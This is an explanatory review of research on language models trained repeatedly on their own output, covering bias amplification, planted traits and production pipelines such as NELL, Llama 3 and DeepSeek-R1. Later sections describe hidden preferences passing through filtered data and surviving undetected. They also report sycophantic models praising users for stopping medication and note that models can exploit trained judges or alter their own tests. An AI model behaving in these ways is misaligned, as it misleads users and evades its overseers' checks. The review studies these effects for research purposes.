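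Training on school mathematics and everyday situations, with no MMLU topics, also raised the immediate MMLU score by 5.1 points. Mathematics word problems don't teach anatomy or law, so the model can get half of the gain without practising the tested subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base, which already scored 72.0% without reasoning, gained just 3.1 points from the full method. Most of the Gemma model's large gain therefore looks like better access to knowledge it already stored, and Sick and colleagues say that their method can only amplify existing knowledge.

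The loop seems to have improved how the models work through problems as well as how readily they recall facts. With reasoning allowed, the same small model improved from 72.7% to 80.9% on school mathematics and from 27.8% to 34.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, although the GPQA gain is only about 13 of 198 questions. The larger Gemma 4 E4B gained 4.1 points on MMLU even with reasoning.

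Performance outside the trained topics depended heavily on which topics were combined. Sick and colleagues trained the small model on combinations of topics from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). They then tested it on four benchmarks that none of the topics targeted, including MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Training topics | MATH-500 | Average of the four untargeted tests |
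|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.5% | 43.6% |
| MMLU and HellaSwag | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | 55.8% | 45.5% |
| MMLU and GSM8K | 64.1% | 47.5% |
| All three | 51.6% | 44.4% |

The average score never fell, but in one mixture the score on competition mathematics dropped by 8.5 points. Adding the everyday topics to MMLU and GSM8K turned a gain of 7.6 points into a loss of 4.9. These scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the damage built up over the rounds or happened early.

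### An interpreter that supplies the answers

Martin Schröder, of the small company Swedish Embedded, studied a loop with a much more reliable source of answers in *The Frontier Must Grow*. Qwen3-4B writes short Lua programs and predicts what each one will print, and an interpreter then runs the program to get the correct output. Schröder registered the procedure and the criteria for success before the runs.

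A program enters the training pool if the model gets at least one of four predictions wrong. The three rounds added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs, and each round trained the original model afresh on the whole pool. Unlike STaR without hints, this loop can learn from problems that the model never solves. By round 3 the model still mispredicted about half of the programs it proposed, so it still had more to learn.

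Schröder ran the loop four times with different seeds and tested the models on 2,340 new programs. The models had to predict each program's output without reasoning first.

| Source of the training programs | Number of programs | Accuracy on the new exam |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 8.3% |
| Loop, after round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| Loop, after round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| Loop, after round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
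| Original model, one round | 900 | 12.4% |
| Original model, one round | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Accuracy doubled, but a single round of training produced three quarters of that gain when the original model wrote and selected all 2,100 programs itself (last row). The loop scored 2.1 points higher than this single round, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.6, but it also used 57% more training steps in total. The experiment therefore shows that more checked data helps, but not that an improved model writes better data.

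Singh and colleagues had found that three rounds beat one large round by a similar margin, 1.6 points. Both results slightly favour repetition, but neither is strong enough to establish a benefit. A better generator may add almost nothing here, as seen earlier with rephrased documents.

The new exam also showed that an older one had overstated the gain from the first round. Schröder had built the older exam from 889 programs that the original model had failed to predict in four attempts. On that exam, the number of correct predictions rose from 12 to between 92 and 131 in the first round. On the new exam, the first round gained 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When an exam contains only programs that the original model failed, a later model's score can rise a lot but can barely fall, so it goes up even if training only changes which programs the model gets wrong.

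### Answers lost between rounds

The same study shows that random variation is easy to mistake for forgetting. On the older exam, the round 3 models missed 14% to 30% of the questions their round 2 predecessors had answered correctly. But each round 3 model had started from the original weights and trained on all of its predecessor's data and more, so no later update could have overwritten earlier learning.

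To find out how much of this was noise, Schröder retrained the round-3 models on identical data with a different seed. Average accuracy hardly changed (16.9% against 16.7%), but individual answers did. In one pair of models, 87 programs changed in one direction and 57 in the other. Most of the losses between rounds therefore probably came from the randomness of training. Experiments that track single facts across rounds need the same control to distinguish forgetting from this randomness.

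In an earlier series, Schröder carried the weights from round to round instead of restarting. All four runs improved in the first two rounds, but in the third round, one stalled and another got worse. The later series with restarts did better on the same exam, but he also changed the selection of programs and the amount of data, so restarting may not be the reason.

The original model also did far better than any of the trained models when it reasoned first, predicting at least 47.3% of the new exam correctly, compared with 16.7% for the round-3 models answering immediately. As with the Gemma model on MMLU, training let the model answer immediately some of what it could already work out by reasoning. The interpreter could in principle have taught it more than that, but the results on this exam don't show that it did.

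### Checks that don't test correctness

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) compared several ways to filter the code that programming models wrote for their own training. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter chose 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those.

One external filter kept programs that compiled as valid Python. Another rejected short or repetitive programs. The self-checks kept a quarter of the programs, either those most predictable to the model or those it rated most clearly as good. None of the filters tested whether a program did what the prompt asked.

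The table shows the share of problems solved on two tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order. For each kind of filter, it lists only the one that ended with the higher HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Before training | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, external filter | Round 5, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% / 29.4% | 7.3% / 1.9% | 7.9% / 3.4% | 10.4% / 5.8% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% / 49.2% | 10.4% / 17.2% | 9.2% / 9.8% | 12.2% / 6.6% |
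| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% / 58.2% | 4.3% / 8.2% | 9.8% / 12.7% | 12.2% / 7.1% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% / 38.8% | 13.4% / 21.4% | 17.1% / 9.0% | 13.4% / 17.5% |

Every model scored far lower at the end of each training loop than at the start. Filtering with a self-check gave the best HumanEval+ scores for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that stable self-training needs external verification. They do show that an external check can be nearly useless for the task.

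For example, when programs were filtered by whether they compiled, about 90% of those Qwen2.5-Coder trained on ran successfully by round 5, compared with 33% without a filter. But a program can run and still return the wrong result. The compile check passes most wrong programs as well as most right ones, so it barely changes the odds in the earlier calculation.

The self-check had a different weakness. Song, Cai and Zhao report that the model rated its programs more and more highly while it solved fewer problems. Higher ratings alone wouldn't make the filter useless, because it always kept the top-rated quarter. But by round 5, Qwen2.5-Coder's ratings no longer picked out even working code. Only 32% of the selected programs ran successfully, about the same as with no filter.

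In another test, Song, Cai and Zhao made 5% of each round's data fresh, verified examples. The model ended with 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% when it trained only on its own filtered programs. This seems to contradict the theory that a little real data removes most of the error, but the comparison is small, and the theory assumes a model that learns only the frequencies in its data. None of the main loops trained on human-written code alone, so the training settings (3,000 steps on 5,000 programs every round) could have caused part of the damage.

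The unit tests in Singh and colleagues' programming loop were a better check because they compared each program's output with the expected output. Accuracy in that loop rose at first, whereas these models ended with large drops in accuracy.

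## Experiments on whether habits and biases grow from round to round

If a model begins to flatter its users or favour a political party, these habits can enter the training data inside answers that are otherwise correct. A unit test that rejects wrong programs can't detect them.

Whether a habit then grows depends partly on whether the filter passes answers that show it more often than others. The odds calculation is the same as for right and wrong answers. If a model flatters the user in 30% of its answers, the filter passes flattering answers twice as often as others, and each student copies the filtered answers exactly, the share rises to 77% in three rounds. If the filter were neutral and each student picked up only 90% of the habit, the share would drop to 18% after five rounds.

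### The pull towards what a model already favours

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply a theory called iterated learning, which cognitive scientists use to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Every learner starts with the same beliefs P<sub>0</sub>(h) about how likely each habit h is. It reads data d from its predecessor and updates by Bayes' rule,

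P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × P<sub>0</sub>(h),

where p(d | h) is the chance that habit h would produce that data. It then adopts the most probable habit and writes data for the next learner. In a loop with restarts, the original model's weights play the part of the starting beliefs.

Suppose every learner initially gives a flattering style a probability of 20% and a plain style 80%. In the flattering style, 70% of answers contain praise, compared with 30% in the plain style. A learner that reads three answers adopts the flattering style only if all three contain praise, which happens 34% of the time when its predecessor flatters. If many chains each start with a flattering learner, 34% still flatter after one round, 14% after two and about 4% in the long run.

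The 4% is well below the original 20% because each learner picks the most probable style. If learners picked at random in proportion to their updated beliefs, the long-run share would be exactly 20%. Repetition therefore tends to weaken a planted habit that is unlikely under the original model. It exaggerates the original model's own preferences only if something, such as a low temperature, favours the most likely option.

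Ren and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the learners' beliefs eventually concentrate on a single habit, one that was most probable under the starting beliefs. If a filter rules out some habits, the beliefs concentrate on whichever remaining habit was most probable at the start.

In one experiment, language models worked out which objects switch on a light, using examples from the previous round. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the rounds, the models grew more confident that the screen didn't switch on the light, especially when the examples gave little evidence either way. With no filter, the final rules from one version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples, compared with 7.0 when the model checked its own rules and 7.7 when an external interpreter checked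 them.

In a second test, models invented acronyms, starting from 20 examples of which 8 (40%) were common words. Repeated imitation raised that share to 97.5%, while a filter that passed only uncommon words to the next round held it to 34%. Both tests changed only the examples in the prompt, so they support the theory but don't show what fine-tuning does.

### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues tested fine-tuning directly. They began each run by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples of one of seven traits: mystical bliss, harmful advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy (flattery and uncritical agreement), pessimism about Nvidia shares, and contempt for humanity. In every later round, the current model wrote new training data by answering neutral prompts, such as requests for advice about work or health.

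GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions for each trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points above the score of the model first trained to have it.

| Training method | Restart each round | Carried weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | traits mostly held steady or faded, with erratic growth in some small runs | the same erratic pattern for hopelessness, the trait tested |
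| Fine-tuning on documents | growth in 12 of 270 trials | no clear growth in tests on one 4-billion-parameter model |
| Training on preferences | little or no growth | strong growth for bliss and optimism, moderate for contempt, minimal for harmful advice |

Whether a trait grew under fine-tuning on answers depended on tiny differences in the data. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40, but it nearly disappeared by round 6 when the first model was trained on 26. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 examples, and it lasted at least 20 rounds in a longer test. Small samples cause the same kind of random drift in the statistical models.

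Roe and colleagues also repeated runs that had shown growth. When they kept the first trained model and changed only the later random seeds, growth appeared again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they retrained the first model as well, it appeared again in 1 of 170. Some drop was likely because they had chosen these runs for their growth, but a drop this large suggests that much of the growth depended on chance in training the first model.

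When a habit or bias grew strongly, the model's writing usually deteriorated. One superstitiously optimistic model ended up producing mostly emojis, and hopeless models repeated the same apology. Roe and colleagues describe this as a natural safeguard, since people would notice a broken model. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, as some models stayed superficially fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

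The main supervised runs all restarted from the original model, so they don't show what happens when each round continues training the previous round's model. The few runs that did continue from the previous model suggest that this alone doesn't reliably make a trait grow. However, the runs on answers tested only one trait and the runs on documents used only one small model, so they don't rule out slow growth in a long question-and-answer loop.

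### When each round prefers the latest model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from where it started that round.

Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's answer as rejected. If the latest model is slightly more mystical than the original, each round rewards that difference again. The effect accumulates when each round starts from the previous round's weights. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of a mystical answer by 1.5. A model that starts at 10% would reach 46% after five rounds and 87% after ten, whereas a single round starting from the original model would bring it only to 14%.

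When each round continued from the previous round's weights, bliss and superstitious optimism generally grew across a wide range of settings, and some runs levelled off at an extreme. When training restarted each round, these traits generally grew only with both a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round. The judge still rated most of the amplified models as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

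Growth also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier instead of the original model. But these experiments assume that someone always prefers the newest model's answers, and they didn't test whether real users do.

Ren and colleagues found a similar effect with a more ordinary preference. They trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of its own answers that another model had ranked for helpfulness, and the answers kept getting longer as the model improved. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness, but demanding brevity too strictly made the answers much less helpful. A developer also has to notice the unwanted habit before adding such a rule.

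### Studies in which existing biases grew

Other experiments started with biases already present in the models or their human-written training texts. Roe and colleagues cite work by Ze Wang and others in which a political bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, grew as the model trained repeatedly on political articles it had written.

Political bias doesn't always grow. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues trained small models on five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing posts by US senators. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh model on a sample from a growing pool of model-written posts and new human posts. By the 20th round, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing starting points had both moved towards neutral. A moderately left-wing starting point had moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one had crossed to the left.

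These movements are all consistent with a pull towards one mildly left-wing position, wherever the chain began. Iterated learning predicts roughly this if the original models favour such a position. But another language model judged the political lean of the posts, so if it misplaced the neutral point, a reduction in lean could look like a reversal.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied stereotypes about gender and work. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written, discarding the earlier ones each time. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it wrote about half of each text. In the other, it saw three human examples and wrote a complete biography.

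After each round, the model read real biographies and chose each person's profession from two related options, such as nurse and physician. The table gives the typical difference, in percentage points, between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession.

| Training text and starting weights | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, carried weights | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
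| Continuations, restart | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Complete biographies, carried weights | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Complete biographies, restart | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not run |

The comparison with the human-text control is good evidence that the generated biographies widened the gap. The evidence for steady growth is weaker, because much of the increase came in the first round. When weights were carried over between rounds and the biographies were complete, the gap almost returned to its starting value. By then the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so the gap may have shrunk because the model had become less capable rather than fairer.

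The gender gap moved in a clear direction for some professions and swung back and forth for others. With carried weights and continuations, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points. For fashion models, the gap went from 7 points in favour of men to 21 points in favour of women in round 4, then to 24 points in favour of men in round 5. The overall figure squares each profession's gap before averaging, so random swings can raise it even when stereotypes don't grow.

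Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before standard measures show a decline. The first round supports this, since the gap rose while MMLU scores changed little. Their evidence from falling perplexity is less convincing, because they measured it on the text each model had just trained on. MMLU later fell from 42.1% to 32.1% when each round started from the previous round's weights and trained on continuations, but repeated training on human biographies also lowered it, to 34.6%.

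Proskurina and colleagues found growth where Roe and colleagues mostly didn't. Carrying weights over from round to round doesn't explain the difference, because the gap Proskurina and colleagues measured also widened when the model was restarted each round. The origin of the bias is a more likely explanation. Roe and colleagues planted unusual personalities with a few dozen examples, whereas the link between women and nursing was already in the model. The theory predicts that a restarted model will drift away from a planted habit and towards an existing one. The measures also differ, and a modest rise would not have met Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold. Separating these explanations would require running a planted trait and an existing bias through the same loop.

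### Traits in data that never mention them

Deleting every visible example of a habit from the training data may not remove the habit. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect occurred only when the student and teacher started from the same model, or at least behaved very similarly.

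A loop that trains copies of one model normally meets this condition. The generator could pass on an unrelated preference even while writing accurate answers about chemistry.

One proposed explanation is that tokens share weights, so a change that makes certain numbers more probable can also make "owl" more probable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied LoRA's rank, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights.

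The effect also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). At one LoRA rank, training raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt, the share was only 12.9%. The paper therefore calls the effect fragile, which is somewhat reassuring. But many self-training experiments use LoRA, and a developer may well use the same system prompt throughout, so the effect could still occur in practice.

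Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a hidden preference through ten rounds of training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then in each round trained a fresh copy of the original model only on numbers generated by the previous model. The models fine-tuned to prefer owls mentioned them in every test answer. That rate fell to 55.6% after one round and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first round, the preference lost an average of about 10% of its remaining strength per round.

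These rates probably aren't typical of such chains, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers based on how many of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. The researchers also found that a model can carry a preference without showing it. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-round models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. A developer who tests with only one prompt could miss such a trait.

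### What filtering can and can't remove

A model can pass on a preference through ordinary text as well as through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred dolphins wrote faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Training a student model on them raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A filter that checks paraphrases for accuracy would not remove the faithful ones, even though they pass on the preference.

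*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found hidden transfer in every task it tested, even after filtering by keywords and by GPT-4.1. Its strength varied a great deal. In the summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes didn't transfer at all. The paper also presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance.

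Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, look for traces of bias across a whole dataset instead of judging each example separately. They convert the answers into numerical representations of their meaning, subtract those of clean answers, and compare the difference with a list of topics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when they knew which model had written the data, and 0.46 when they didn't. In a self-training loop, the developer knows which model wrote the data but may not have clean answers to compare with.

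Filtering can also fail simply because mild examples of a trait remain in the data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini models' habit of sometimes doubting that the year was 2026. When the researchers trained one Gemini model on another's answers to 10,000 prompts, the habit carried over. Removing the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates made almost no difference.

Keeping those prompts but replacing the Gemini answers with answers from other models removed the habit. The team thinks hidden transfer of the kind Cloud described is an unlikely cause, because the two Gemini models started from different weights. Replacing the answers may have worked because it showed the student the desired behaviour, whereas deleting them left it to generalise from the remaining Gemini answers. In a self-training loop, the replacement answers would have to come from outside the model.

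## What systems in use show

Researchers ran the experiments so far to study the loop itself, and most stopped within twenty rounds. Developers have also built such loops to produce systems they wanted. These loops run for longer or on a much larger scale, but the developers change many things at once and rarely include a comparison run.

### NELL

The longest-running example, the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), is older than today's language models. Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010. The program collected facts from web pages and trained on them to find more. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) covers its first 67 days.

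The team supplied 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each. One component learned phrases that surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X". Others used lists on web pages, the form of names, and rules linking known facts. In each round, the components proposed new facts, the program accepted the best-supported ones as "beliefs", and the components retrained on the enlarged collection. The loop drew on documents and accumulated data, and this version never removed a belief once it was accepted.

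After 66 rounds, NELL had stored 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked a sample of 100 new beliefs from each third of the run. The last column is calculated from their estimates.

| Rounds | New beliefs | Judged correct | Implied number of wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Each percentage comes from a sample of 100 and is uncertain by up to 10 points, but the fall from 90% to 57% is far too large to be chance. The last third of the run still added about 43,000 true beliefs. The run accumulated both knowledge and errors, and 74% of the whole collection was correct at the end.

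One chain of errors in NELL began with the true belief that cookies are baked goods. Because the phrase "are enabled in" often follows "cookies" on web pages, NELL learned it as a sign of baked goods and used it to identify "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The component that classified names by their form gave the same result because the name ends in "cookies", and NELL accepted it. The designers had wanted components that make independent errors, but these two had learned from the same belief, so their agreement was weak evidence.

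NELL's confidence formula had the same weakness. A candidate found through c different phrases got a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>c</sup>, so four phrases were enough to pass the 90% threshold without support from any other component. The formula treated the phrases as independent evidence, but they aren't independent if NELL learned all four from one mistake.

Compounding errors explain only part of the decline. Carlson and colleagues point out that the easiest facts come first, so later rounds need better extraction to maintain the same accuracy. The mix of categories also shifted, because an accurate category eventually runs out of true members to add, while an inaccurate one can keep adding wrong ones. The sampled record labels were all correct throughout, but the number of new ones fell from 1,384 in the first third to 748 in the last. New card games rose from 584 to 2,472, while the share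 judged correct fell from 40% to zero, apparently because of casino spam.

### How people corrected NELL

During those 67 days, people's only role was to screen the rules that NELL proposed for inferring new facts, and they approved 92% of them. One rejected rule would have classified media companies that are blogs as New York newspapers.

According to the team's overview, quoted by History of Information, NELL had about a third of a million facts after six months, 71% of them correct. Precision was 90% to 99% for three quarters of its categories and relations, but 25% to 60% for many of the rest. From June 2010, reviewers spent about five minutes on each category and relation every few weeks, labelling the most blatant errors. NELL then trained on these labels together with its own. A spot test in July found a precision of about 87%.

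One such review of the original 178 categories and relations would take about 15 hours, which is little work for a gain of 16 points. But the team had no uncorrected copy of NELL for comparison, and some of the gain may have come from removing labelled errors rather than from better learning. The collection also kept growing, reaching nearly 440,000 beliefs by October, according to *NELL*, Carnegie Mellon University's profile of the project.

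NELL went on to complete more than a thousand rounds. By July 2017 it stored about 117 million beliefs, only 3% of them with high confidence. Its reading accuracy had improved over the years. People had supplied more than 85,000 corrections in the first 802 rounds, and later versions could drop beliefs. Some errors persisted, such as the belief that phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", name positions in a sports team.

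NELL keeps its facts in a database, so learning a new fact can't overwrite an old one, whereas in a language model's weights it can. NELL's history is therefore evidence about how errors spread, but not about forgetting.

### Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of further training after the initial training on general text. In each round, the developers collected new human rankings of answers and sampled new training data from the latest models. For each prompt, the best current model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a second model trained on human rankings picked one. The report does not make clear whether each round continued from the previous round's weights.

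The best-known finding concerns code. Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. The largest, with 405 billion, did not benefit from training on its own data and sometimes got worse. The developers responded by adding checks:

1. The model writes a programming problem inspired by a random piece of existing code, then a solution.
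2. Software checks the solution for syntax errors and similar faults.
3. The model writes tests, and a computer runs the solution on them.
4. If anything fails, the model sees the error messages and revises its work.
5. Only examples that pass every check enter the training data.

This produced about a million examples. Roughly 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision.

The report supports the common view that running code turned a failing loop into a successful one, but doesn't prove it, because it gives no scores for the largest model with and without the check. The check is also only partly external. A computer runs the tests, but the model writes them and may change them when its solution fails. If the model misunderstands the problem, its solution and tests can contain the same mistake.

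Llama 3's developers tried a stricter filter for code. They had earlier versions of the model grade examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Test scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard problems. The developers restored the balance between quality and difficulty by revising the answers to some of those problems until they passed. Early rounds of data also contained stylistic habits, such as too many emojis and exclamation marks, which the developers cleaned up with simple rules.

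For facts, Meta's developers followed the principle that this stage should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than teach it anything new. The model wrote questions about passages from its original training text, answered each question several times without the passage, and graded the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers trained the model to decline the question. In a closed loop with majority voting, a wrong answer given that consistently could have become the training label.

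One of Llama 3's developers told the podcast Latent Space that this stage used basically no human-written answers, just "pure synthetic data from Llama 2". That is more accurate about who wrote the answers than about where the information came from, since people also ranked answers, edited some of them and supplied small amounts of other data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

### DeepSeek-R1

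The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages.

R1-Zero then wrote solutions to thousands of problems. The developers kept the correct, readable ones, then had another model polish them and people verify the results. They trained the base model on this small set to make Dev1, and applied more reinforcement learning to make Dev2. Dev2 wrote a much larger set of about 600,000 reasoning examples with correct answers. The developers added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and trained the base model on the combined set to make Dev3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, confirms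 that this step "starts anew" from the base model. A last stage of reinforcement learning produced R1.

So data passed from a trained model to a fresh copy of the base model twice. The table shows scores on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and IF-Eval (following instructions).

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
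| SimpleQA | 30.3% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

Dev3 did not inherit the weights Dev2 had learned through reinforcement learning, yet it did at least as well in mathematics. Training on the 600,000 written solutions was enough to give the restarted model the skill. The developers don't report training a copy of Dev2 on the same examples, so this doesn't show that restarting works better than continuing to train Dev2.

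The factual scores suggest that the process added little general knowledge. R1 answered almost exactly the same share of SimpleQA questions as R1-Zero. The drop to 17.8% and the recovery to 28.2% probably came from changes in how well the model could use what it had stored. The training between those two scores consisted of reasoning problems, which are unlikely to have taught it thousands of unrelated facts.

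DeepSeek's developers used fixed rules to reward reasoning, such as whether an answer matched a reference or passed test cases, because a model can learn to exploit a trained judge. In the last stage they used trained judges for helpfulness, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to such exploitation.

### Later reports

Other systems have used the same arrangement. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which specialised models wrote examples, a filter selected among them, and the base model trained on the result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those that followed the R1 recipe. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), models specialised in different subjects wrote the training data, and a filter removed answers that mixed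 languages or contained needlessly long reasoning. The student model started from a checkpoint saved before any of the specialist training.

This is a restart. Besides limiting forgetting, it lets one student combine several specialists that have drifted apart. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also aims to combine specialists, using on-policy distillation. *InfiX-V1* (2026) likewise distils specialists into one model, after initial fine-tuning on public and generated data checked by rules, program execution and model graders.

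*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the strongest endorsement of generated data. Its developers kept to standard training methods and credit "essentially all" of the gains to larger, more varied and more checkable generated tasks. The tasks came with reference solutions, and the developers removed duplicates and adjusted the difficulty. Because they improved scale, variety and checkability together, their statement doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

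*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) comes closest to a model teaching itself one subject. Its developers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate problems for its own training in operations research, which covers tasks such as planning and scheduling. They compared sets of 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples and chose the set of 10,000 for further cleaning. They apparently expected correcting those examples to help more than using 50,000.

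### Machine-written text on the web

Developers also train on model output unintentionally. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately generated text, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As people publish more such text, new models are trained on some of the output of earlier ones.

The machine-written share of the web is hard to measure. Detection software has to infer authorship from style, and a page that a person drafted and a model polished is neither fully human-written nor fully machine-written. The share in a training set can also differ greatly from the share on the web, because developers discard some pages and repeat others. Meta's developers, for example, gave less weight to text they had identified as low quality and added more mathematics.

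Successive frontier models have kept improving despite this exposure to model output, which is strong evidence against the claim that any reuse of it must lead to collapse. The improvement is also consistent with the controlled experiments in which models degraded much less when the original text stayed in the training data.

Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model beat its Llama 2 predecessor by a wide margin on most tests, but this doesn't show that the machine-written text was harmless, because Llama 3 also trained on seven times as much text. If recycled text lowered a model's score by two points and the additional data raised it by ten, the developers would see an improvement of eight. Average scores could also rise while the model lost rare facts.

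These improvements also do not test a closed loop, because each generation of models receives new human text, human rankings, reference answers or the results of running code. In the loops that Meta and DeepSeek describe, feedback from outside the model repeatedly favoured correct or useful answers, as in the more successful reasoning experiments.

### What developers don't publish

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these ingredients mattered. A company may disclose that it filtered its data, but not how many wrong answers got through or which model wrote which examples. To measure the effect of self-written data, it would have to train a second model with the same computing budget on human or independently generated text. That is expensive at this scale and has little commercial benefit for a company that already has a good model.

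Published recipes are also a biased sample, because companies write reports about models they decide to release. If ten teams tried repeated self-training and seven abandoned it, the public record might contain only the three successes. Meta's remark about its largest model, one sentence in a long report, is a rare exception.
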